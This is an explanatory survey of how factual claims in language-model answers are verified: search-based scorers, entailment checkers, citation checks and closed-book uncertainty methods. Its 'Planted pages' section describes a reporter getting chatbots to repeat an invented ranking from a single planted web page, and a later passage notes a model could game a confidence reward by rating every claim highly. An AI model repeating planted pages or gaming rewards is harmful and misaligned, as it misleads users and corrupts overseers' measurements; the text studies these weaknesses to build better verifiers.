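VeriScore sets *K* separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested. The median was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models make. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 out of 100. A later version averaged fewer than nine sentences and scored 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to its shorter answers.

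Longer answers also tend to be less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, evidence supported 94.5% of the facts in those of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. Their experiments suggest that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and adds less reliable ones. A high *K* rewards these additions.

Some scores with this name use a different formula. VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore, counts all checkable claims towards recall, whether or not the evidence supports them. The answer in the example would get a recall of 50/64 and a score of 0.79 instead of 0.70.

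### Cutting the number of searches

The average answer in the *VeriFastScore* data (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) has 14 sentences and 23 checkable claims. For an answer of this size, VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the results, which takes about 100 seconds in total.

VeriFastScore searches before it extracts any claims. It sends each sentence of the answer to Google and pools the resulting snippets, about 186 per answer. A small Llama model then receives the snippets and the whole answer, and in a single call it lists the claims and labels each one supported or unsupported. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on verdicts from VeriScore. When they gave GPT-4o the same task with only three examples, it did badly and found no claims in 29% of the answers.

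The VeriFastScore paper reports that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. The average times it gives, about 23 seconds for VeriFastScore and 104 seconds for VeriScore, imply a factor of only 4.5, so the 6.6 figure may be an average of the speedups on individual answers.

VeriFastScore's scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for 12 models correlate at 0.94. Of the single claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66%, gave a different one on about 18%, and left out 15%. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but a weaker one for identifying which claims in an answer to distrust.

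EAVer, from September 2026, makes far fewer searches. Zheng and colleagues trained small language models to run the whole process, including deciding whether to search. The model first lists the claims in an answer. It labels each claim with its main subject and the model's confidence in it (high, medium or low), and groups claims about the same subject.

If the model has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges them all without searching. If it has medium or low confidence in any of them, it runs a search for the group, writes a one-sentence memo of the names, dates and numbers that matter, and uses the memo to judge every claim in the group. The memo stays in the model's context, so the model can also use it for later groups. The instructions allow at most eight searches per answer.

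To teach this procedure, Zheng and colleagues gave the correct claims and verdicts to Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger Anthropic model. It then wrote demonstrations in which it searched and reasoned its way to those verdicts without mentioning that it already had them. Automatic checks filtered out some demonstrations, leaving 1,447 for training.

Zheng and colleagues compared EAVer with earlier systems on two sets of answers: VeriFastScore's test data, labeled by VeriScore, and FaStFact-Bench, labeled by human annotators. One of the earlier systems was FIRE, released in 2025, which keeps searching on a claim until it can decide. EAVer's figures are for the version based on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column gives the share of unsupported claims that the verifier accepted.

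| Verifier | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, machine labels | Macro-F1, human labels | Misses, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAVer | 3.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 36% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 36% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 50% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 47% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 69.3 | 48% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 65.1 | 72.2 | 42% |

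EAVer used about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore and had the best macro-F1 on both sets. But it accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, and on the machine-labelled set it accepted slightly more of them than VeriFastScore did (42% against 38%).

The machine-labelled results measure agreement with VeriScore, not whether the claims are true. VeriScore itself scored only 63.4 against labels from its own earlier run. The new run used a different language model and fresh search results, which probably explains much of the disagreement and suggests that the labels are not very stable.

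The human labels are better evidence, and on these EAVer scored less than two points above Claude Opus 4.8 without search. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model behind the older pipelines in this test, scored 70.7 on its own, higher than any of those pipelines. This doesn't show that searching made GPT-4.1 worse, because each system's score covers a different selection of claims. The scoring counts only claims that match one on the human list, and the older pipelines often split answers into claims differently.

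More searching did not make EAVer more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence rule, the average number of searches on the human-labelled set rose from 4.1 to 7.7, and macro-F1 fell from 74.1 to 72.2. Removing the memos also increased the number of searches and lowered the score.

The savings depend on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. On the machine-labelled set, its verdicts matched the labels for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims, so confidence is a rough guide at best. When the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of claims, it never runs the search that could correct it. When it does search, the claims in a group share one memo, so a memo based on a bad page can lead to wrong verdicts on all of them.

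### When search results mislead

A search engine almost always returns something, and a page can contain most of a claim's words without bearing on whether it is true. Annotators who judged VeriScore's search results found that the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 36% of the time, and the tenth result 13% of the time. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the snippets mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, so the results neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

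Pages on the right subject can also confuse a verifier. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a broad search returns pages that contain both years, and the verifier can easily pick the wrong year. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such familiar subjects explain why EAVer did worst on claims of medium confidence. Claims with rare names or technical terms lead to narrower queries and better-matched pages.

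Search snippets make claims harder to check because they leave out the surrounding text. ElementCheck, which checks most sentences whole, has a variant that downloads the full text of the top five pages and selects the most relevant passages. This gives the verifier more context, but it takes longer and doesn't make the pages more reliable.

Rajendhran and colleagues found that a search can return both supporting and conflicting passages for the same claim, and that this can flip VeriFastScore's verdict. ElementCheck records an unresolved conflict as "not enough evidence", which is safer. Visible conflict seems fairly rare, however. Annotators of VeriScore's results found it for only 7 of 320 claims.

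A more serious problem is that pages may agree because they copied the same source. Suppose three pages each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a claim. If their authors worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If two copied the third, the chance is still 20%, even though the verifier sees three pages that agree.

Min and colleagues found an error on Wikipedia. A passage credited the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with several awards for his film *Kick*, but the news article it cited did not support this, and a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. Any site that copied the passage would appear to confirm the claim.

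Zheng and colleagues found that between 24% and 67% of the links that older pipelines retrieved for an answer were repeats. A program can easily remove those by comparing addresses, but copied text on a different site is harder to recognize, especially if somebody has reworded it.

Outdated pages can mislead a verifier because their claims were true when written. For example, a page from 1960 could correctly say that the Golden Gate Bridge had the longest main span in the world, and a verifier that read only the snippet might accept the same claim today. VeriScore gives the verifier the title, link and snippet of each result but no separate publication date, so the verifier has to infer the date from the text, if it can.

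Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about the same claims.

### Planted pages

People can also create false evidence on purpose. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain described testing this in 2026. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and ranked himself first.

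In a BBC article that the Namibian Sun reprinted, he wrote that he based the ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, an event he had invented. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results were all repeating the ranking, sometimes with a note that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as real.

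Germain had chosen an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that practically nobody searches for the topic, so a single page can dominate the results. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* notes that AI search tools may rely on just one source.

This was one reporter's demonstration on a trivial subject, and the chatbots were answering questions, not checking claims. But the same page could mislead a verifier. If VeriScore searched for the claim that Germain won the championship, it would probably find his article and nothing that contradicted it, so the claim would count as supported under its rules.

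Fraudulent shops exploit the same weakness. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands were affected most, probably because the risky sites had fewer genuine pages to compete with, which is also why Germain's page did so well.

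One defence is for search engines to remove planted pages. According to the Ukrainian news report *AI-чатботи легко обманути* (24tv.ua), Google changed its spam rules after the BBC's investigation to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google can now demote sites that do this or remove them from its results. Researchers still got its systems to repeat other invented facts after the change.

A verifier can also give more weight to sources with a good record. BAFE does a simple version of this by checking Wikipedia before the open web. But it sends every fact that Wikipedia doesn't support to Google, including facts that Wikipedia contradicts, and then accepts whatever the search results support. A planted page could override Wikipedia this way. Treating Wikipedia's contradictions as final would prevent that, but it would not have stopped Germain's article, because Wikipedia didn't cover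 the invented championship. A verifier that ignored the open web would be safe from such pages, but it would raise the same false alarms as FActScore.

Another option is to require support from at least two independent sources. Germain's article would have failed that test, since it was the only source for the ranking. But a more determined author could publish the same story on several sites under different names. The rule would also reject many true claims about obscure subjects. The vote of thanks to Joseph Strauss, for example, might appear only in the engineering society's minutes. None of the verifiers described above tests whether two pages have the same origin. A verifier could still show which pages it relied on, so that readers would know to be careful when a claim's only support was the winner's own website.

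## Checking claims against documents the model was given

Sometimes the documents that should support an answer are already at hand, so the verifier doesn't need to search for them. A user may have pasted in an article and asked for a summary, a company's chatbot may have answered from policy documents, or a research assistant may have attached a citation to every sentence. In each case the verifier has to decide whether a specific text supports a specific claim, which is a test of groundedness.

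### How an entailment classifier scores a claim

In strict logic, a text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is, but verifiers use a looser standard. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) counts a claim as supported if a careful reader would infer all of it from the text without assumptions or outside knowledge. For example, "The council approved the plan after months of debate" supports the claim that the council debated the plan, but not that the debate was heated.

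An entailment classifier is a language model, often a small one, trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether one text entails the other. Given a passage and a claim, it returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither.

HallDetect, the claim-by-claim detector that Oukelmoun and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a classifier with 435 million parameters, which needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. A language model first copies the claims out of the answer. HallDetect then divides the source into one, two, four, eight and sixteen parts. This produces up to 31 overlapping passages, some short enough to isolate a single sentence and others long enough to hold evidence from several. The classifier compares each claim with each passage, and HallDetect keeps the best result on either side:

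score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about a council that approved a plan to extend a light-rail line. According to the story, the mayor said the extension would shorten commutes, and one council member voted against it. A summary of the story makes three claims, and the probabilities below are illustrative, not measured:

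| Claim in the summary | Entailment | Contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the line | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

HallDetect scores the whole answer by subtracting the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1, and flags the answer if the result is 0.5 or more. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is set to 1, however well the source supports the other claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this rule, which lets one confident contradiction flag the whole answer, because an auditor would rather check a false alarm than miss an error.

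In practice, a low-confidence contradiction can be enough to flag a summary. The story doesn't mention parking, and the closest the classifier found to a contradiction was a sentence about bus routes, but the parking claim alone would still have been enough to get the summary flagged.

The rule can also make the verdict depend on noise. Suppose nine claims in an answer score 0.9 and the source doesn't mention the tenth. Both probabilities for the tenth claim would be low, so its score would be close to zero. A score of +0.01 would give the whole answer a result of 0.43, which passes, while a score of −0.01 would give it a result of 1, which fails.

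Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on four datasets, using three language models to extract the claims. The ranges below cover all three models. Precision and recall refer to flags on whole answers.

| Dataset | Material | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Summaries of news articles | 58–64% | 96–100% | 0.73–0.77 |
| FalseSum | News summaries with planted errors | 53–62% | 86–95% | 0.68–0.73 |
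| PubMedQA | Biomedical questions and answers | 31–51% | 89–98% | 0.46–0.67 |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues | 21–22% | 82–95% | 0.33–0.36 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinations but raises too many false alarms. On the dialogue summaries, almost four in five of its flags were wrong. It still had the best F1 on three of the four datasets, though it was compared only with methods that run on similarly modest hardware. On biomedical answers, a crude measure of similarity between the answer and the source sometimes did better.

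### Small checkers and large models

Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, and they call that comparison the most important next experiment. Tang, Laban and Durrett released MiniCheck in 2024 as a family of small models trained to read a document and a claim and estimate the probability that the document supports the claim. A single probability can't distinguish a claim that the document contradicts from one it doesn't mention. But MiniCheck takes little compute to run, and Metropolitansky and Larson note that the makers of its 7-billion-parameter version reported that it outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from the same year, on standard tests.

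Small models also won SciHal 2025, the scientific-claims competition that Schopf and colleagues entered. One task used three labels: entailment, contradiction and unverifiable. Another kept entailment and divided the failures into seven kinds: unrelated and unverifiable, related but unverifiable, misrepresentation, missing information, numeric error, entity error, and opposite meaning. The longer list is more useful to an editor, who can correct a wrong number but may have to delete a claim unrelated to its source.

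The organizers began with real questions to a research assistant and had a language model alter 75% of the claims to produce enough errors of each kind. Schopf and colleagues won the three-label task with three small classifiers that voted on each claim. Their F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.60. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, two much larger models that received only instructions, scored 0.49 and 0.43. Schopf and colleagues came second on the eight-label task with 0.50.

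The small models may have scored higher because they had learned the annotators' habits, not because they are better at judging support. They had trained on the annotators' labels, and the annotators were inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower, at 0.44, when it had to split each claim into parts first. It rejected claims over one unsupported detail, whereas the annotators tended to accept a claim if the source supported its general meaning.

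### Following a claim back through several steps

Systems write many answers in several rounds. To summarize a novel, for example, a system may summarize each chapter, combine those summaries into longer ones, and write the final summary from the result. Every round can introduce errors. Comparing the final summary with the novel can show that a claim is unsupported, but not which round introduced the error.

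VeriTrail, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, works backwards through the intermediate texts:

1. Start with the texts from which the model wrote the final answer, and number their sentences.
2. Have a language model list the numbers of the sentences that bear on the claim. A program discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation.
3. Have the model judge the claim on that evidence as "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive".
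4. Move one round back. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, look only at the texts behind the passages that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", look at the texts behind everything just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. Repeat until the search reaches the source, runs out of texts, or produces a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

Suppose a final summary of a novel includes the claim that Clara inherited a mill from her uncle. The same claim appears in the summary of the novel's first part, so the first verdict is "fully supported". The chapter summary says only that Clara took over the mill after her uncle died, which doesn't establish that she inherited it. In the chapter itself, she buys the mill at an auction. VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim was fully supported and so traces the error to the summary of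 the first part.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. People had judged whether the sources supported the claims. Each cell in the table lists the figure for the books first and the news second. Precision and recall are for flagging unsupported claims.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall |
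|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one "not fully supported" | 74 / 77 | 44% / 55% | 87% / 90% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 85 / 80 | 76% / 85% | 71% / 56% |
| Retrieving the most similar passages, then judging | 70 / 75 | 40% / 66% | 70% / 58% |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 62 / 72 | 30% / 75% | 60% / 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro reading the whole source | 61 / 50 | 34% / 29% | 31% / 70% |
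| GPT-4.1 Mini reading all or most of the source | 61 / 63 | 68% / 61% | 18% / 29% |

VeriTrail's mistakes depend on when it stops looking for support. If it stops the first time it fails to find any, it catches almost nine in ten unsupported claims, but about half of its flags are wrong. If it keeps looking, it finds support it had missed and wrongly flags far fewer claims, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 Mini missed more than 80% of the unsupported claims about the books, even with the full text. Newer models may well do better.

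VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, not much less than the $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotators. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, it cost $0.09 to $0.14 per claim, and Metropolitansky and Larson report that it still beat the other methods.

Tracing accounts for only part of the improvement. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but selected evidence by similarity instead of with a language model, the system generally did no better than ordinary retrieval on the books, though tracing did help on the news.

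VeriTrail traced 47% of the errors it caught in the book summaries to the middle round, 32% to the final summary and 20% to the first round. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar proportions, but the human labels can't confirm them because they cover only the final claims, not where each error entered. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators look for the origin of errors in "deep research" systems, in which several language-model agents plan a search, take notes and write a report. The annotators compare each sentence of the report with the plan, the notes and the list of web pages the agents had checked.

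VeriTrail can mistakenly approve a claim when the source supports only part of it. One such claim was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine. The articles supported this for member states but not for NATO as an organization. The model approved the claim even though its reasoning included this distinction.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation points the verifier to a source, but that source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support only a weaker one.

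Early chatbots invented sources very often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a study by Walters and Wilder that found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested web links cited by ten models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that test, 3% to 13% of all links were invented, though a few of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

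A link that no longer works should be treated differently from one the model invented, because an archived copy of the page may still support the claim. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had an archived copy, but none of those from GPT-4.1 did. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, instructs verifiers not to treat a page they can't open as a contradiction. *InsightRAG* (2026), which concerns surveys of scientific literature, instead marks claims "unsupported" when their references can't be verified.

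Invented sources are now rare in some settings. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from models that could search biomedical databases, and only 0.7% did not lead to a real record. But 15.9% of the citations that led to a real record pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. With a judge from a different family of models, this figure was 10.6%, and no medical experts have checked either result. In one case, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic disease and cited a study of eye medicine that never mentions a vaccine. The 91% figure was roughly right despite the wrong citation.

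A source can also be on the right subject but contradict the claim it is cited for. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal reports, describes a report that cited a real judgment about a family's property. The report presented one party's argument as the court's conclusion, but the court had rejected that argument. A reader who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

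The third fault is overstatement. For example, a study may find that people who take a drug have fewer strokes, and an answer may cite it for the claim that the drug prevents strokes. Rates for overstatement alone are hard to find, partly because a judge may record it as partial support, a label that can also apply when a paper supports only half of a claim and doesn't contradict the rest.

Studies also disagree about how to count citations that only partly support a claim. *InsightRAG* counts overstated claims as partially supported, and its "supported" rate includes both partially and fully supported claims. VeriTrail would mark the partially supported ones "not fully supported". A high support rate in one paper may therefore include claims that another paper's method would flag.

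### A test on legal citations

Lawyers often add a note in parentheses after a citation explaining what the case shows, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used these notes to build PARCEL, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a court decision supports a claim about it.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview extract more than 700 notes from 85 briefs filed with New York's highest court. They discarded quotations and simple statements of fact, and kept 180 notes as examples of style. A language model then wrote 849 accurate notes about 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025. Given the full text of each decision, the model also wrote altered versions of these notes. The decisions contradict about 1,700 of the altered notes and neither support nor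 contradict about 850, which brings the total to 3,396 claims.

For the contradicted claims, the model swapped names, reversed the outcome, changed a condition or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. For the "not found" claims, it added a precedent the decision never cites, a plausible detail such as the length of a defendant's sentence, or a statement that the court declined to address an argument the decision never discusses.

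Seven models each read a whole decision and one claim, then marked the claim as supported, contradicted or "not found". Demir and Canbaz define a model's false entailment rate, or miss rate, as the share of contradicted and "not found" claims that it marks as supported.

| Model | Accuracy | False entailment, overall | Contradicted claims | "Not found" claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 97% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
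| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every model approved "not found" claims more often than contradicted ones, at average rates of 15.4% and 4.3%. Llama accounts for much of the gap, but without it the averages are still 9.9% and 4.3%. The difference is probably because one conflicting passage is enough to establish a contradiction, while a model has to consider the whole decision to establish that something is missing.

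Invented precedents were the hardest alteration to judge, with an average accuracy of 72%. This result depends heavily on Llama, which got only 24% right. The other six models averaged 83%, about the same as for arguments the court had supposedly declined to address. Among contradicted claims, models had the most trouble when a claim attributed the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse.

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. Some contained very small changes, but the models also repeatedly approved claims that were legally correct but absent from the opinion. One claim described a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", while the opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. That section does cover leaving the scene of such an accident, so the models seem to have relied on what they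 learned in training. VeriTrail made a similar mistake when it approved a claim that Nvidia works with other "tech giants". The articles named Alphabet and Oracle but never called them tech giants.

Whether the legal example is an error depends on what the verifier may assume. A lawyer who knew the statute might accept the description as a fair paraphrase. Some of the other "not found" labels are also debatable. For example, a full decision that never mentions a precedent arguably contradicts a claim that the court relied on it. Demir and Canbaz report no human check of the labels as a whole. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored best, but it may have had an advantage because it had also extracted the examples that set the style of the claims.

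Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because they rarely all get the same claim wrong. But on 4.7% of the claims, at least four of the seven models were wrong, so a majority vote would have been right about 95% of the time, less often than Gemini 3 Flash Preview alone. A vote might still help if it included only the stronger models.

### When the document itself is wrong

A faithful summary of a false document passes all these checks. For example, an accurate summary of Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog ranking would get a perfect score. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that their score measures consistency with the source, not real-world truth, and that relying on it too heavily could create a false sense of security.

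The objection is right, but the checks are still useful, because someone who has to answer a misleading report needs an accurate account of what it says. A reader may take "supported" to mean "true", so a product should name the document in the label, as in "supported by the leaflet". It should also check whether the answer used the right documents. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests several versions of a small research agent. The version with the best support rate had support for 58% of its cited claims, but it had found only 40% of the papers that a good answer should cite.

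Testing the document itself requires a separate search. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) includes instructions for a model to identify a document's central claim, look for other sources that confirm or refute it, and check whether the institution the document cites publishes such work. The model must then label the document "real" or "mis", for misleading. If it finds no confirmation, it must choose "mis", so a true finding that nobody else has reported gets the same label as a fabrication.

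## Checking claims without outside evidence

A closed-book check uses no search results or supplied documents. It relies on what a model learned in training, or on signs that the model was unsure when it wrote the claim. The main attractions are speed and low cost. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) timed several methods with an 8-billion-parameter model. Judging a claim against five Google snippets took about 950 milliseconds. Asking the model without the snippets took 250 milliseconds, and reading off the probabilities it gave to the claim's words took 30 milliseconds.

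A closed-book check also works on text that is too private to send to a search engine. A planted page like Thomas Germain's can't affect the result unless it was in the model's training data. But the check can't verify claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and it gives readers no source to open.

Most closed-book methods return a single score instead of one of three verdicts. A bad score can mean the claim is false or only that the model lacks information about it. A model not trained on the engineering society's minutes would have low confidence in the claim about the vote of thanks to Joseph Strauss, even though the vote took place. The accurate label for such a flag is "low model confidence", not "false".

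Researchers usually compare these scores by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are, so a method with a high AUROC can still flag mostly true claims when false ones are rare.

### Asking the model for a probability

The simplest check is to ask a model whether the claim is true. A program can then read the probability the model assigned to "true", which is more informative than the answer alone.

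In P(True), a method from 2022, a model judges its own answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model first answers the same question several times. It then receives all of those answers, followed by the most probable one and a choice between "(a) True" and "(b) False". The probability it assigns to "a" is the confidence score. The prompt can also include up to 20 solved examples, which improve the result.

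Farquhar and colleagues tested P(True) on five sets of questions with six open models, and its AUROC averaged 0.698. P(True) seemed to improve with model size. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters and dates from 2023, so current models may do better.

Developers can also train a model to write its confidence next to each claim, as Liu and Wang did. On FactBench, a benchmark of long answers, the stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.54 before training, which is hardly better than guessing, and 0.67 after. On biographies, the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, and the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 12 to 19 percentage points. The share of correct claims in the biographies rose from 46% to 66%.

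Liu and Wang trained confidence and accuracy in separate stages. When they rewarded both at once, the model could raise its reward most easily by giving every claim high confidence. Their labels for correct and incorrect claims came from VeriScore, which searches Google, so the model partly learned to predict what a search-based verifier would decide.

### Comparing several answers

A model that has learned a fact tends to state it every time, whereas a guess often changes from one answer to the next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this difference to check a model's claims from the text of its answers alone. It asks the model the original question 20 more times, at a setting that makes word choice more random. For each sentence in the first answer, a language model then judges whether each new answer supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5,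 and the average is the sentence's score. If six of the new answers support a sentence and 14 do not, its score is 0.7.

SelfCheckGPT has four other versions. One uses an entailment classifier, and another measures how similar the sentences are. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the new answers lead to the same choices. The fourth, which needs the least compute, finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the answers.

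Manakul and colleagues tested these versions on 238 passages, mostly about people, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all thresholds. The middle column covers entirely invented sentences, excluding those from passages that were invented throughout.

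| Method | Finding any error | Finding invented sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Average word probability from GPT-3 | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Rarest word in the sentence | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Entailment classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Asking a language model, with a Wikipedia paragraph instead of new answers | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

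Random flags would already be right 73% of the time, so the score of 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. Picking out invented sentences in passages that also contain true ones is closer to what readers of current models' output need. On that task, replacing the new answers with a paragraph of real evidence raised the score by 12 points.

The best version takes a lot of computation. To check a passage, it generates 20 more and judges each sentence against all of them, which took about 160 judgments for the average eight-sentence passage in the test. Manakul and colleagues found that four new passages worked nearly as well as 20, as the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

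### Semantic entropy

A method that measures variation in wording will overstate a model's uncertainty, because answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measure variation in meaning. They aim to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a different one, although the instructions were identical.

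The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model or an entailment classifier decides this.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If *p*ᵢ is the probability of meaning group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

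The standard version calculates *p*ᵢ from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A "discrete" version instead uses the fraction of all the answers that are in the group, so it needs only the answers' text. It did about as well in the tests.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge opened. Six answers say 1964, three say 1965 and one says 1959. The discrete version gives

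−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The entropy would have been 0 if all ten answers had agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had differed. A developer who set the threshold at 0.5 would get a flag here, even though the most common answer, 1964, is right. All answers to a question share one score, so 1964 and 1959 would get the same flag.

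Over the same questions and models as before, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping. Some of its mistakes came from the grouping. One question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and a model's answers included both "1998" and "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and reported a confabulation, though few people asking would have cared about the difference.

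Longer answers need an extra step, because a model that rewrites a biography may cover different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. They then collected three new answers to every question and calculated the entropy of those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 people, this method beat both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was narrowly ahead only after they had discarded the most suspicious 20% of claims.

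### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement between answers is evidence that the model is consistent, but the answers can still be wrong. If a model has learned a popular misconception from thousands of web pages, all ten answers will probably repeat it. They will form one group, and the semantic entropy will be 0, the same as for a correct answer that the model gives every time. SelfCheckGPT would also fail to flag the claim. Sampling more answers doesn't help, and asking a second model helps only if it hasn't learned the same misconception.

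Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors, or for systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that confabulations were still a large part of the problem, because semantic entropy predicted wrong answers better than methods that could in principle also catch other kinds of error. This is reasonable evidence about the models they tested, but weaker evidence about newer ones, whose remaining errors may be of a different kind.

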